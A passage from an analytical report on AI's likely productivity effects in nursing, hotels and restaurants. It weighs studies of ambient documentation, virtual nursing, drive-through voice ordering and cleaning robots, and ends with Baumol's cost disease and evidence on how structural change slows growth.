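The nurses thought they had saved 31 minutes, about twice what the observers measured. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them may contain similar errors. The nurses also rated their records as somewhat less complete than before, although this could be due to chance because the researchers tested many outcomes. Nobody checked the records, so the app may have saved some of the time by producing less detailed notes. The nurses' satisfaction with their workplace did not change.

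The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the homes could have contributed to the saving. The app's maker employed the lead author and all the observers. Outside researchers trained the observers, who received no bonus tied to the results, but the observers knew which shifts came after the app was introduced.

The closest comparable figure from American hospitals comes from Bon Secours Mercy Health, a large health system that uses "ambient" software, which listens while nurses work and drafts entries from the audio. HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing* reports a saving of 20.6 minutes per 12-hour shift for nurses with an average of 4.5 patients, again about 3%. The health system's nursing leaders also give a figure of 36.3 minutes, but they extrapolated it from what the whole system might save if other units matched the best ones. The lead author has since become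 chief nursing officer at Microsoft, which sells this type of software.

Nurses have to change how they work to get these savings. AONL's *Understanding nurse communication key to effective ambient AI use* reports that many nurses at Mercy, a different health system, were uncomfortable saying aloud what they were doing, and that Mercy had to train them to do it. Nurses also check the transcripts for accuracy.

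Hospitals could save some documentation time without AI. Jacques (2025), in *Evaluating Nurses’ Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, cites research in which redesigning the forms alone saved 10 minutes per shift. Nurses in New York told Jacques and her team that they had to enter the same finding about a patient's skin or position in several places. AI would look very productive if it filled in all these duplicate fields, but a hospital could remove them instead.

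A better test is under way at the University of Wisconsin. *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration, describes a stepped-wedge trial with 250 participants, in which groups start using the tool at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The trial began in May 2026 and is due to finish in December 2026.

### Results for doctors

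Most research on AI note-taking concerns doctors, who typically write a single account of each conversation, a task that suits a language model well. A hospital nurse instead makes roughly 630 to 880 entries in a 12-hour shift, by the estimates Jacques cites, and many record things that nobody says aloud.

Clinicians at Jefferson Health who used ambient AI closed patients' charts up to 39% faster and spent up to 16.6% less time on records after hours (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*). The study covered physicians and advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. Advanced practice providers saved 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. But nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe much as doctors do, so the results provide little evidence about staff nurses on a ward.

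In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, clinicians finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6 hours earlier for patients they sent home. These results don't necessarily mean less work, because they measure when a note was ready rather than how long anyone spent on it.

*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a 2026 review, includes a rare result on how AI affects output. In a study across several sites, clinicians with AI scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and saw 0.49 more patients a week. A clinician with 40 hours of appointments would save 67 minutes a week, enough for two or three short visits, but the average gain was about half a visit. Even clinicians who control their own appointment lists seem to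 use only a small part of the saved time to see more patients, and ward nurses have less control over how many patients they see.

### Nurses on a screen

Many American hospitals now use virtual nurses, who work remotely by video. They admit and discharge patients, explain treatments, and watch for falls. They are human nurses, though some use AI for the monitoring. If a virtual nurse spends 20 minutes on a discharge that used to take a bedside nurse 20 minutes, the hospital has moved the work without saving any labour. It saves labour only if the virtual nurse works faster, for instance because nobody interrupts her.

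Bedside nurses are divided about how much virtual nurses help them. Muir, Maye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 880 registered nurses for *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients*. Of these, 57% said virtual nurses had not reduced their workload, including some who said it had increased. 53% saw an improvement in quality, though only 11% thought it was a large one. Attitudes may improve with experience. *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting*, based on interviews with 16 people involved in a pilot at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, found that staff moved from resistance to acceptance.

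*Virtual nursing implementation and 30-day patient readmissions* compares two similar groups of 4,662 discharges from nine hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Virtual nurses assisted with the discharges in one group, and bedside nurses handled those in the other in person. Patients returned through the emergency department within 30 days after 3.7% of the virtually assisted discharges and 13.3% of the in-person ones.

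A better conversation at discharge probably isn't enough to prevent nearly three-quarters of returns. Nurses may have chosen video for patients who were alert, spoke fluent English and had family at home, and matching patients on their recorded risk would not account for much of that difference. The study is therefore weak evidence that virtual discharge cuts returns so sharply, though it is decent evidence that it does no harm.

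### Warning systems and rotas

AI can also help a hospital without saving nurses time. Subbe and colleagues cite an estimate that failures in monitoring cause up to 26% of preventable hospital deaths. Many hospitals use simple scores based on vital signs to spot patients who are getting worse, and newer systems learn the warning signs from past records.

Rossetti and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, CONCERN, in a randomised trial covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 patient stays. CONCERN uses data on when and how often nurses make entries, because nurses tend to check and chart more when a patient worries them. The risk of death was more than a third lower in the units that used it, and stays were about a tenth shorter.

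Shorter stays could matter more for productivity than faster note-taking. If every stay were a tenth shorter, the same beds could take about 11% more patients. The nursing work per patient would fall by less than a tenth, because patients usually need the most care when they arrive and the least just before they leave. The system also depends on the record-keeping that other tools aim to reduce. If software makes entries automatically at regular times, it could erase the pattern that reveals a nurse's concern.

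Scheduling tools are meant to put the right number of nurses on each shift. They have potential because workloads vary a good deal between units and between day and night. *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts* found this variation in nine units of a teaching hospital, where nurses averaged about three hours of direct care and more than four and a half hours of indirect care per shift. Using such a tool to move a nurse from a quiet ward to a busy one could raise output without speeding up any task.

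*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a critical report from the AI Now Institute, draws on focus groups to describe a fictional nurse who has to work a shift she asked to have off because she cannot find anyone with the power to override the scheduling system. The story is evidence of a problem that hospitals should take seriously, but it does not show whether scheduling tools save hours or how often they fail.

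### If AI halved the records

Suppose a nurse works a 12-hour shift and spends 25% of it, or three hours, on records. If AI halves that time, she saves an hour and a half, or 12.5% of the shift, and the same work takes 10.5 hours. If she spends the saved time caring for more patients, she can handle 12/10.5 times as many, or about 14% more.

That 14% allows for the records that the extra patients need. If she instead gives more care to the same patients and this adds no paperwork, her time for everything except records rises by about 17%, from 9 hours to 10.5.

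The savings measured so far in nursing studies are much smaller than an eighth of the shift. Saving 15 minutes in an eight-hour shift, or 20.6 minutes in a 12-hour shift, would allow about 3% more work. Even the extrapolated saving of 36.3 minutes would allow only about 5% more.

### Are records and coordination large enough for big gains?

A more optimistic view is that these tools are new and that AI could save time on coordination as well as records. In Singapore, the two together took 55% of registered nurses' task time during the day. An older American study of 767 nurses, cited by Ivziku and colleagues, found 35% for documentation and 21% for coordination. If AI halved the time spent on both, nurses could do nearly 40% more work, a large gain for a job that many people think AI can't help with.

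In a survey of acute care nurses by the research firm KLAS, 79% said they lose time to unproductive charting, and 34% said they spend at least three hours a week on duplicative or unnecessary entries (Becker's Hospital Review, *79% of nurses lose time to unproductive charting*). Three hours is about 8% of a 36-hour week. These nurses may have overestimated the time, as the German nurses did, but even an hour and a half a week would exceed the savings from speech tools so far.

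Current AI tools can help with only part of nurses' work, but AI has improved a great deal since Schwabe and colleagues collected their data between September 2024 and July 2025. Today's models can summarise a long patient record, which could shorten the 104 minutes that Singapore's nurses spend reading. A model that copied doctors' notes into the nursing record would save the Welsh nurses much more time than a dictation app saved the German ones.

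The 40% figure is still far too high. Registered nurses in Singapore did two or more things at once for 209 minutes of a daytime shift. If a nurse types while talking to a colleague and AI takes over the typing, the conversation still takes as long, so she saves no time. Halving coordination would also mean halving the conversations in which staff decide what to do for a patient. Someone also has to read what AI writes, which uses up some of the time saved.

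A saving of 5% to 10% of the shift seems plausible where nurses have a lot of record-keeping and the software handles both reading and writing. That would be worthwhile, and it is two or three times what the studies have measured. The saving would probably be smaller for enrolled nurses and care aides, who do more of the physical work.

Less paperwork might also keep nurses from quitting. In the KLAS survey, nurses with more unproductive charting were more likely to be burnt out and to think about leaving. But Xia and colleagues found that nurses who left and nurses who stayed had both spent 33.9% of their shift in the record. Those who left had devoted more of their activity in the record to giving medicines, which AI barely changes. This is a reason not to assume that less paperwork would improve retention, though the study covers only one hospital in one year and does not rule out an effect.

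### Why saved minutes may not mean more patients

Staffing rules can prevent a hospital from using nurses' saved time to treat more patients. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on ordinary medical and surgical wards, so a nurse there who saves an hour and a half by using software still cannot take a sixth patient. England has no fixed legal ratio, but official guidance treats more than eight patients per registered nurse during the day as a sign of increased risk. Legislators could relax such rules if AI proved safe, though nurses' unions would probably resist.

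Even without a rule, a small productivity gain may not let a ward employ fewer nurses, because nurses and patients come in whole numbers. The Welsh wards planned for one nurse and one healthcare assistant for each bay of six beds. A 14% gain would let that nurse look after 6.9 patients, just under seven, but the bay has only six beds. A hospital could combine the time saved by many nurses and employ fewer of them, but only if it reorganised its wards.

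Like the night receptionist, a nurse has to stay after the paperwork is done. Registered nurses in Singapore had the least to do between four and five in the morning, but they still have to be on the ward then because a patient may stop breathing at any moment.

Legal responsibility also limits the time AI saves. Clinicians in the 14 emergency departments had to review, edit and sign the drafts that AI wrote. Wells and Park report that hospitals often expect nurses to use new tools without telling them who is responsible for a mistake. A nurse who could lose her licence over a wrong dose has good reason to check each entry, and if checking takes as long as writing, the tool saves her no time.

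Where wards are short of staff, the time AI saves may go to work that nurses now skip or do unpaid. Because of staff shortages in Wales, nurses routinely covered two bays, and they finished their records during breaks or after the shift. If AI gave them back their breaks, they would be better off. But the hospital would pay for the same hours and treat the same number of patients, so its measured productivity would not change.

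### How statistics count health care

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with 50,000 paid hours of nursing, and AI frees 3% of those hours. If the hospital cuts those 1,500 hours and still treats 1,000 patients, output per nursing hour rises by about 3%. If nurses spend them instead on comforting patients and explaining their treatment, output per hour stays the same unless the statistics account for the better care.

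Patients in the UK mostly do not pay for treatment, so the Office for National Statistics cannot use prices to value it. It counts activities such as operations and appointments and weights each by its average cost, so a hip replacement counts for much more than a blood test. In its estimates of public service productivity, it also adjusts for quality, using measures such as survival, waiting times and patients' experience. Better nursing raises output in those estimates only if it improves one of these measures. The UK's GDP figures generally do not include this adjustment to health output.

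American statisticians measure health care output by taking what hospitals and doctors receive and removing the effect of price rises, using price indexes for particular treatments. If a hospital improves its nursing but charges the same for a stay, its measured output does not change. An ideal price index would treat better care at the same price as a price cut, but statisticians can make that correction only when they have a good measure of quality, and they lack one for most nursing care.

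Better care can even reduce measured output. If virtual nurses did prevent about ten emergency returns for every hundred discharges, patients would be healthier, but the hospital would record fewer treatments. Its productivity would not necessarily fall, because staff would also spend fewer hours on those returns. But the figures would leave out most of the benefit to patients.

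## Evidence from hotels and restaurants

Hotels and restaurants charge for their services, so statisticians can measure their output more easily than a hospital's. Restaurants and bars alone employ about 7% of US private-sector workers outside farming, as Goolsbee, Syverson and colleagues report in *The Curious Surge of Productivity in U.S. Restaurants* (2025). But most published figures on AI in hotels and restaurants come from companies that use or sell it, and few of those figures cover staff hours.

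### What the work consists of

The table divides four common jobs by kind of work. The entries for cleaners and receptionists follow the task lists of the US Department of Labor.

| Job | Physical work | Face-to-face work | Information work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Chopping, frying, plating, cleaning the kitchen | Little, except with other staff | Ordering stock, planning menus, sometimes rotas |
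| Waiter | Carrying food, clearing and laying tables | Greeting guests, advising on dishes, handling complaints | Entering orders, preparing bills |
| Hotel cleaner | Making beds, scrubbing bathrooms, moving linen | Occasional requests from guests | Reporting damage, requesting repairs |
| Receptionist | Tidying the lobby, setting out breakfast | Welcoming guests, answering questions, calming angry ones | Bookings, room assignments, bills, nightly accounts |

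Cleaning is almost entirely physical. Of the 19 tasks that O*NET OnLine lists for hotel and household cleaners, only two, reporting damage or theft and asking for repairs, consist mainly of passing on information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that these cleaners spend 97.9% of the workday on their feet, and that more than 95% of them have to work in low postures such as crouching or kneeling.

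Most of a hotel desk clerk's tasks involve information, but clerks do much of this work in front of a guest. In O*NET OnLine's *Hotel, Motel, and Resort Desk Clerks*, 95% of clerks report constant contact with other people. Like nurses who type while they talk, they may save little time if software fills in the forms. Theirs is the hotel job that AI could change most, but the US has only about 264,000 desk clerks. Cleaning, which AI could change least, employs 1.36 million people, though many of them work in hospitals or private homes.

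Cooks and waiters do some information work too, but in short bursts between physical tasks. A waiter may enter an order in 30 seconds and then spend several minutes fetching drinks.

### Why saved minutes are hard to use

Restaurant staff produce the service as customers consume it, so time saved during a quiet hour usually becomes more time waiting for customers. Staff can chop onions in advance, but they cannot serve dinner before the guests arrive. A factory, by contrast, can make goods on a quiet morning and sell them on a busy evening.

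Few people want to travel to work for a two-hour shift, so it is hard for restaurants to hire staff only for the rush. In scheduling records that Goolsbee and colleagues examined, only about 10% of restaurant shifts were shorter than four hours, and the average was 6.8 hours. A restaurant that needs three extra people from seven to nine in the evening will often also pay them for much of the afternoon.

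Small teams make it even harder to turn saved minutes into fewer paid hours. The average US restaurant had 17.9 employees in 2022, and people in the industry work about 25 hours a week, which comes to roughly 64 staff hours a day. If the restaurant is open for 14 hours a day, four or five people are working at a time. To manage with one fewer person, it would have to save more than a fifth of the team's work, and staff with spare time would have to be able to do other jobs, such as a cashier filling in as a cook.

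A hotel desk that is open day and night needs 168 staff hours a week, however quickly the receptionists finish their paperwork. Closing the desk from eleven at night until seven in the morning would save 56 of those hours. In a hotel that also uses 300 hours of cleaning a week, total hours would fall from 468 to 412, and output per hour would rise by nearly 14%. Somebody would still have to respond when a guest gets locked out or a pipe bursts. One person on a video link could answer questions for several hotels, but couldn't deal with a burst pipe.

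Saving time helps most at peak hours, when customers are queuing. Even then, a restaurant produces more meals only if it speeds up the slowest step. If the slowest step at a drive-through is cooking the burgers, taking orders faster just moves the wait from the speaker to the window.

### AI at the drive-through

McDonald's and IBM tested automated voice ordering in more than 100 US restaurants before ending the trial in 2024. Fortune (2024) described videos in which customers received items they had not ordered, including nine sweet teas. McDonald's said it was still confident that voice ordering had a future in its restaurants.

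McDonald's is now testing a successor, ArchIQ, which runs on Google's technology. PYMNTS (2026) reported a June claim from a franchisee's account that about 90% of more than a million orders had needed no help from staff. The US test covers only five restaurants, so the count probably includes orders from elsewhere. The company plans to start a US rollout in 2027, according to *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (PYMNTS, 2026). The system will also track stock and weigh bags before they leave the window.

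Independent shoppers provide better evidence than the chains do. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study*, they placed 120 orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The AI took at least part of the order on 92 visits and finished 77 orders by itself. Visits averaged 5 minutes 14 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 15 seconds for the same brands in the main study. The study therefore found no clear gain in speed, but with so few visits and waits that vary by several minutes, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 or 30 seconds.

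Accuracy improved from 82.5% in 2025 to 90.8%, or about ten more correct orders out of 120. Nearly three in ten shoppers still had to repeat something. Intouch sells mystery shopping to restaurant chains, including checks on voice AI. It therefore has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to favour the technology.

Estimates of how often AI handles orders without help differ widely. Intouch found that AI completed 84% of the orders it began. *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a trade magazine's report on the same three brands, which put the share of orders without employee intervention at 40%, double the previous year's. The two counts probably define an intervention differently, since chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. For example, only one of them may include cases where a worker just confirms the order.

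The share of orders handled by AI has a limited effect on productivity because taking orders uses little labour. Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain, handles about 1.1 million orders a month with voice AI and plans to have it in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. If 300 drive-throughs now have the system, each takes about 120 AI orders a day. At one minute per order, staff would otherwise spend about two hours a day on them, or about 3% of the 64 staff hours a day in an average restaurant.

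Even this 3% is probably too high, because the person wearing the headset often takes payments or fills cups at the same time. And as long as workers sometimes have to take over from the AI, someone has to keep listening. The figure would be higher at a restaurant that takes far more orders per worker.

AI may also raise sales. It suggested extras on 79% of visits in the Intouch study, 20 percentage points above the rate at the same brands in the main study. If customers accept, sales per staff hour rise, although staff also have to prepare the extra food.

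Taco Bell says AI makes the job easier and helps it keep staff. It uses voice AI at more than 890 drive-throughs, and the supplier reports early signs of lower turnover there, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). Neither company is neutral, but the benefit is plausible in an industry where 3.5% of workers quit in a single month.

The effect on hours would be modest. At that rate, a restaurant with 18 employees replaces seven or eight people a year. If it loses 40 hours to training and slow work for each replacement, it loses about 300 hours a year, or 1.3% of the hours it pays for. Reducing the number who quit by a fifth would save about a quarter of one percent of those hours.

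### Forecasts, rotas and prices

Better demand forecasts could save more labour than faster ordering, because they reduce the time staff spend waiting for guests. If a restaurant might need 40–60 staff hours on a given evening, the manager may schedule 60 to be safe. If a forecast narrows the range to 45–55, the manager can schedule 55. The restaurant serves the same guests, and output per hour rises by 9% without anyone working faster.

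That is an illustration, not a measured result. A restaurant with a good manager may already predict its evenings well, so it would have less to gain. It also cannot cut staff below the few people it needs to stay open. And if the software changes the rota at short notice, employees take on some of the uncertainty that the restaurant avoids.

Forecasting how much food customers will order can also reduce waste. This saves ingredients more than labour, so it raises measured total factor productivity only if the calculation includes ingredients.

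Pricing software can raise revenue without raising productivity. A hotel that lowers its price on a quiet night and fills ten empty rooms produces more with nearly the same reception staff, but one that charges more for rooms it would have filled anyway only earns more. *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that McDonald's pricing software helped coordinate higher menu prices, which the company denies. Even if the software worked as alleged, it would increase profits, not output per hour.

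### When customers do the work

Many restaurants now let customers enter their own orders on a kiosk, a phone or a device at the table. Whether this raises productivity depends on what the customer would have done otherwise. Someone who orders at a counter spends a minute talking to the cashier. If ordering on a screen also takes a minute, the restaurant saves a minute of labour and the customer loses no time. If it takes three minutes, the customer spends two extra minutes to save the restaurant one, but official productivity figures include only the minute saved.

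Tan and Netessine (2017), in *At Your Service on the Table*, studied a chain that introduced tabletop devices in its restaurants at different times. They compared restaurants that had the devices with those still waiting for them.

The published version of *At Your Service on the Table* reports that the tabletop devices raised the average bill by about 1%. Meals became nearly 10% shorter, and sales per minute of a meal rose by about 11%, according to the abstract posted by Tan and Netessine. Staffing did not change.

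The 11% is therefore not a rise in sales per staff hour. Emptying a table ten minutes early increases sales only when another group is waiting for it, as on a busy Saturday evening. Without extra guests, sales per staff hour would rise by only 1%, the increase in each bill. The true gain is between 1% and 11%, depending on how often the restaurants were full.

Takeaway meals have had a much larger effect. Adjusted for price rises, sales per employee in US restaurants had barely changed for almost three decades before the pandemic, then rose by 15% and remained at that level. Sales grew by about 20% and the number of employees by about 5%, while weekly hours hardly changed.

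Goolsbee and colleagues used mobile phone records from more than 100,000 fast-food restaurants and cafés to find out why. The share of visits lasting ten minutes or less rose from about half to more than 60%, and productivity grew most at the restaurants where short visits increased most. For the average restaurant, this relationship implies a productivity gain of about 11%. The implied gain was about 22% at McDonald's but only 4% at Domino's and 2% at Pizza Hut, perhaps because pizza chains already sold so much takeaway food.

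The relationship does not prove that short visits caused the gain, because a restaurant that becomes better organised may both serve more people per worker and get them out faster. The data also contain no staff counts, so the researchers treated every phone that stayed for more than four hours as an employee. But growth in takeaway meals is a convincing explanation, since delivery apps became popular at the same time and stayed popular.

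Some of the work moved to other people. When a family takes dinner home, they lay the table and wash the dishes. If serving them in the restaurant would have taken 30 minutes of staff time and handing over a bag takes 5, the restaurant saves 25 minutes. If the family spends 15 minutes on those chores, the net saving is 10 minutes. Delivery drivers are paid for their work, but those who work through an app usually do not count as restaurant employees.

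Goolsbee and colleagues reply that this matters less in fast food, which already had no table service and few dishes to wash. That is a good reason to treat much of the gain as real. Customers also chose these meals freely, and many presumably prefer eating at home. Still, a takeout meal is a different product from the same meal eaten at a clean table, and the 15% figure is too high if the price index doesn't adjust for the difference.

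Generative AI did not cause this rise, which began in 2020, so the rise is useful mainly for comparison. A change in what customers wanted raised sales per worker several times as much as perfect voice ordering could in the drive-through example, even in work with low AI exposure scores.

### Robots for physical work

Nordqvist quotes success rates for robots of 89.4% on short tasks and 12.4% on household activities, both directly relevant to hotel work. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* describes the second figure as success on "real household tasks", although both tests took place in simulation.

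A robot can be good at short tasks and bad at long ones because a long task requires it to get many steps right in a row. If cleaning a room took 20 steps and a robot succeeded at each 89.4% of the time, it would complete all 20 only about 11% of the time. To finish nine rooms out of ten, it would need to succeed at 99.5% of the steps. The steps in the two tests differ, so it is a coincidence that 11% is close to 12.4%.

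By the same arithmetic, a robot that noticed each failure and tried once more, with the same chance of success, would finish about 80% of rooms. Small improvements in noticing and correcting mistakes could therefore produce a sudden jump in useful work. A robot could pick up a dropped towel and try again, but some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, which ranked these systems, also gives partial credit, scoring entries by the share of sub-goals they complete. This is a fair way to measure research progress, but a hotel can use partly finished work only if a person can easily take over. A robot that strips the beds and empties the bins saves some time, while one that leaves a half-made bed and a wet floor may make the room take longer to clean.

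The results are also about a year old. AI agents that operate computers improved from about 12% to 66.3% on a standard test, according to the same Stanford report. Robots could improve as quickly, but there is less reason to expect it because they have far less recorded experience to learn from and each new machine costs money to build.

A hotel would also have to save more in wages than the robot costs. US cleaners earn a median of $16.66 an hour. Suppose that a person needs 30 minutes to clean a room, that a robot's work takes five minutes to check, and that a person redoes the whole room whenever the robot fails. If p is the robot's success rate, then:

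staff minutes saved per room = 30p − 5

A robot that cleans ten rooms a day for 350 days a year would then be worth the following amounts in saved wages.

| Success rate per room | Staff time saved per room | Wages saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | None; about 1 minute lost | None |
| 50% | 10 minutes | $9,700 |
| 90% | 22 minutes | $21,400 |
| 99% | 24.7 minutes | $24,000 |

A hotel would lose money at the 2025 success rate even if the robot were free. At a 90% success rate, it could afford up to about $21,000 a year for the machine, repairs, electricity and any damage to guests' belongings. Counting employer taxes and benefits would raise these limits, while a robot that managed only five rooms a day would halve them. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would save little more in wages but might greatly reduce damage and complaints.

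Anthropic estimates that robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, which suggests that few machines pass this kind of test today. Hotels and restaurants can sometimes make a machine more likely to pass by using it for one short task in a fixed place instead of a person's whole job.

A Chick-fil-A restaurant in McDonough, Georgia, has a raised kitchen that sends food down to the cars on a conveyor. Giacomazzo (2026) reports in *Chick-fil-A Says AI Won't Be Taking Your Drive-Thru Order* that it can serve up to three times the usual number of vehicles, while people still take the orders and hand over the food. Productivity has not necessarily tripled, since serving so many cars also takes more cooks and a more expensive building. But moving food is a large part of restaurant work, and a conveyor can do it without needing to sense its surroundings.

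Serving robots do a similar job with more flexibility. A 2020 study by Shimmura and colleagues, which Goolsbee and colleagues cite, found that a service robot raised both labour productivity and service quality at a restaurant. The same may not be true of other restaurants. A robot that carries plates saves staff a lot of walking in a large dining room with wide aisles, but may only get in the way in a small café.

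Kitchens also save labour by buying prepared ingredients. US government projections quoted by Nordqvist show employment of food preparation workers falling by 3% between 2025 and 2035, as businesses buy more washed, cut and seasoned ingredients, while employment of restaurant cooks rises by 12.1%. A factory can run its cutting machines all day and store the results, so it avoids the restaurant's peaks in demand. However, the restaurant's own figures overstate the gain, because some of the hours have moved to the factory.

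### Do guests pay for human service?

If guests value being served by a person, a hotel or restaurant that replaces staff with machines sells a worse product. Chick-fil-A has decided to keep using people to take orders because its chief executive considers their hospitality important. Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurants, told Sataua that talking to staff makes the long wait at Chick-fil-A's drive-throughs more tolerable.

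The Intouch figures fit that view. Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-throughs of 13 chains, at just over seven minutes a visit, yet 98% of shoppers were satisfied. Across all chains, satisfaction was 98.6% when shoppers found the service friendly and 26.8% when they did not. But Chick-fil-A also tied for the best-tasting food, which could account for much of its popularity. Shoppers who get the wrong order may also remember the staff as less friendly.

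*Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026) argues that restaurant executives overlook how much customers still want humans. Satisfaction scores and ordering habits suggest a weaker preference, at least for fast food. Satisfaction was 94.2% at the drive-throughs with voice AI, about the same as the average for the whole study. Intouch also cites a restaurant industry figure that takeaway orders make up 75% of restaurant traffic. Most of these customers have already given up table service, and some choose an app to avoid talking to anyone.

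People probably pay for human service mainly when it is part of the reason for going out. A couple celebrating an anniversary may want a waiter who remembers them, and a traveller whose flight was cancelled may want a receptionist who can improvise. The same traveller may prefer a machine when they arrive at midnight and want only a key. A good test would compare the prices of similar rooms in hotels with and without a staffed desk, since guests can say in a survey that they prefer human service even if they wouldn't pay extra for it.

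Where guests pay for attention, AI can still help by taking over work they never see, such as stock checks and nightly accounts. It cannot raise output much by shortening the service, because a waiter who spends half as long with each table gives guests less of the attention they are paying for.

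## What the history of service industries shows

In 1967 the American economist William Baumol argued that services in which customers pay for a person's time and attention become steadily more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. He also argued that these services can slow overall economic growth. Economists have since tested his argument on decades of data. Their results help show what happens when a technology transforms some industries and barely affects others, although the industries that grew slowly in the past are not always the ones least exposed to AI.

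### Why slow industries become expensive

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, sorted activities by the role labour plays in them. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into making it, so manufacturers can keep reducing them. In other work, the labour is what the customer wants. A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to cutting that time. Baumol put teaching, hospitals, restaurants and shops in this second group. He thought their productivity could rise sometimes, but not year after year.

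In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, half make lamps and half serve restaurant meals. Each worker produces ten lamps or ten meals a day and earns $100, so a lamp and a meal both cost $10 if wages are the only cost. New machines then double each lamp maker's output, and lamp makers' wages rise to $200 a day. Restaurants have to pay $200 too, or their staff will leave for the factories. A lamp still costs $10 because each lamp maker now produces twice as many, but a meal costs $20 because each restaurant worker still produces only ten a day.

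People can still afford the meals. A day's wage buys ten of them, as it did before, but it now buys 20 lamps instead of ten, so meals have become more expensive only relative to lamps.

How buyers respond then determines whether restaurants take a larger share of workers and spending. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when people switch more readily to whatever has become cheaper. The table shows the same economy after lamp makers' productivity has doubled.

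| What buyers do | Elasticity | Lamps a day | Meals a day | Restaurants' share of workers and spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep buying one meal for every lamp | 0 | 667 | 667 | 67% |
| Keep spending half their money on meals | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Switch readily to lamps | 2 | 1,333 | 333 | 33% |

If buyers keep buying lamps and meals in the same proportion, growth slows. The first doubling of productivity in lamp making raises the output of each good by a third, from 500 to 667 a day. The second doubling raises it by 20%, and the third doubling by 11%. However much lamp making improves, the economy cannot produce more than 1,000 of each a day, because 1,000 meals would take all 100 workers. In Baumol's model, the economy's growth rate equals productivity growth in the fast industry times that industry's share of workers. If factory productivity grows by 2% a year and factories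 employ half the workforce, output grows by 1% a year. Once factories employ a tenth of the workforce, output grows by 0.2% a year.

Rising incomes can also increase the slow industry's share if people eat out more as they get richer. Baumol expected shops and universities to take up a growing share of the economy because people would keep paying for them. He thought fine restaurants and theatres would shrink, become luxuries or need subsidies.

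### Nordhaus's tests on American industries

*Baumol's Diseases* (2008), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, checked these predictions against US industry data for 1948 to 2001. It found that prices rose faster than average in industries with slow productivity growth, and that the real output of those industries fell relative to the rest, so the proportions did not stay fixed. But outside manufacturing, hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in the industries with fast productivity growth. Buyers cut back on the slow services, but not by enough to stop workers from moving towards them. The US economy was therefore between the first two rows of the table, or rising incomes had pushed it in that direction.

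Errors in the price data could produce part of this pattern. If statisticians overstate the rise in an industry's prices by 1%, they understate the growth of its output and productivity by about 1%, so the industry looks more expensive and more stagnant than it is. Nordhaus (2002) built a separate total, "well-measured output", which leaves out industries whose output statisticians measure poorly.

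### How much the shift has slowed growth

Nordhaus also split productivity growth into three parts. The first is what growth would have been if every industry had kept its original weight in the economy. The second, the Baumol effect, comes from changes in those weights. Suppose manufacturing productivity grows by 3% a year and care by 1%. If each accounts for half of the economy, overall productivity grows by 2%. If care expands to 70%, overall growth falls to 1.6%, although neither industry has slowed, so the Baumol effect is −0.4 percentage points.

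The third part comes from workers moving between industries with different levels of productivity. If one worker in a hundred leaves a job that produces $30 an hour for one that produces $80, average output immediately rises by 50 cents an hour. Some of this gain may not be real, since the second job may produce more only because it uses more equipment or more highly skilled people.

Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021), in *Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe*, recalculated growth in output per hour from 1970 to 2017 as if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1970. Output per hour would have grown by 1.9% a year instead of 1.6% in the UK, and by 1.6% instead of 1.4% in the US. By 2017 it would have been about 15% higher in the UK and 10% higher in the US. The change in industry mix slowed growth more in the UK partly because services' share of the economy rose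 by 24 percentage points there, compared with 13 in the US.

The shift in industry mix explains only about a fifth of the UK's recent productivity slowdown. Productivity grew by 1.7% a year between 1970 and 1985, but by only 0.7% a year between 2002 and 2017. With the earlier period's industry mix, growth in the later period would have been 0.9% a year.

*Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) uses US data on 63 industries from 1949 to 2019. It finds that the shift reduced labour productivity growth by 0.16 percentage points a year and TFP growth by 0.24 points. It reports that Nordhaus's estimates ranged from 0.27 to 0.89 points, depending on the method. His figures are higher partly because he compared the first year's industry mix with the last year's, while Duernecker and colleagues compared it with the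 mix at each point in the period. CEPR's *Structural change and productivity slowdown* attributes 0.3 points, a third of the post-war fall in US productivity growth, to the same cause.

The effect has varied from decade to decade instead of growing steadily worse as it does in Baumol's fixed-proportions case. Duernecker and colleagues found that the shift to services took 0.48 percentage points a year off labour productivity growth in the 1990s but only 0.16 points in the 2010s. In the 1950s and 1970s, the shift slightly raised growth.

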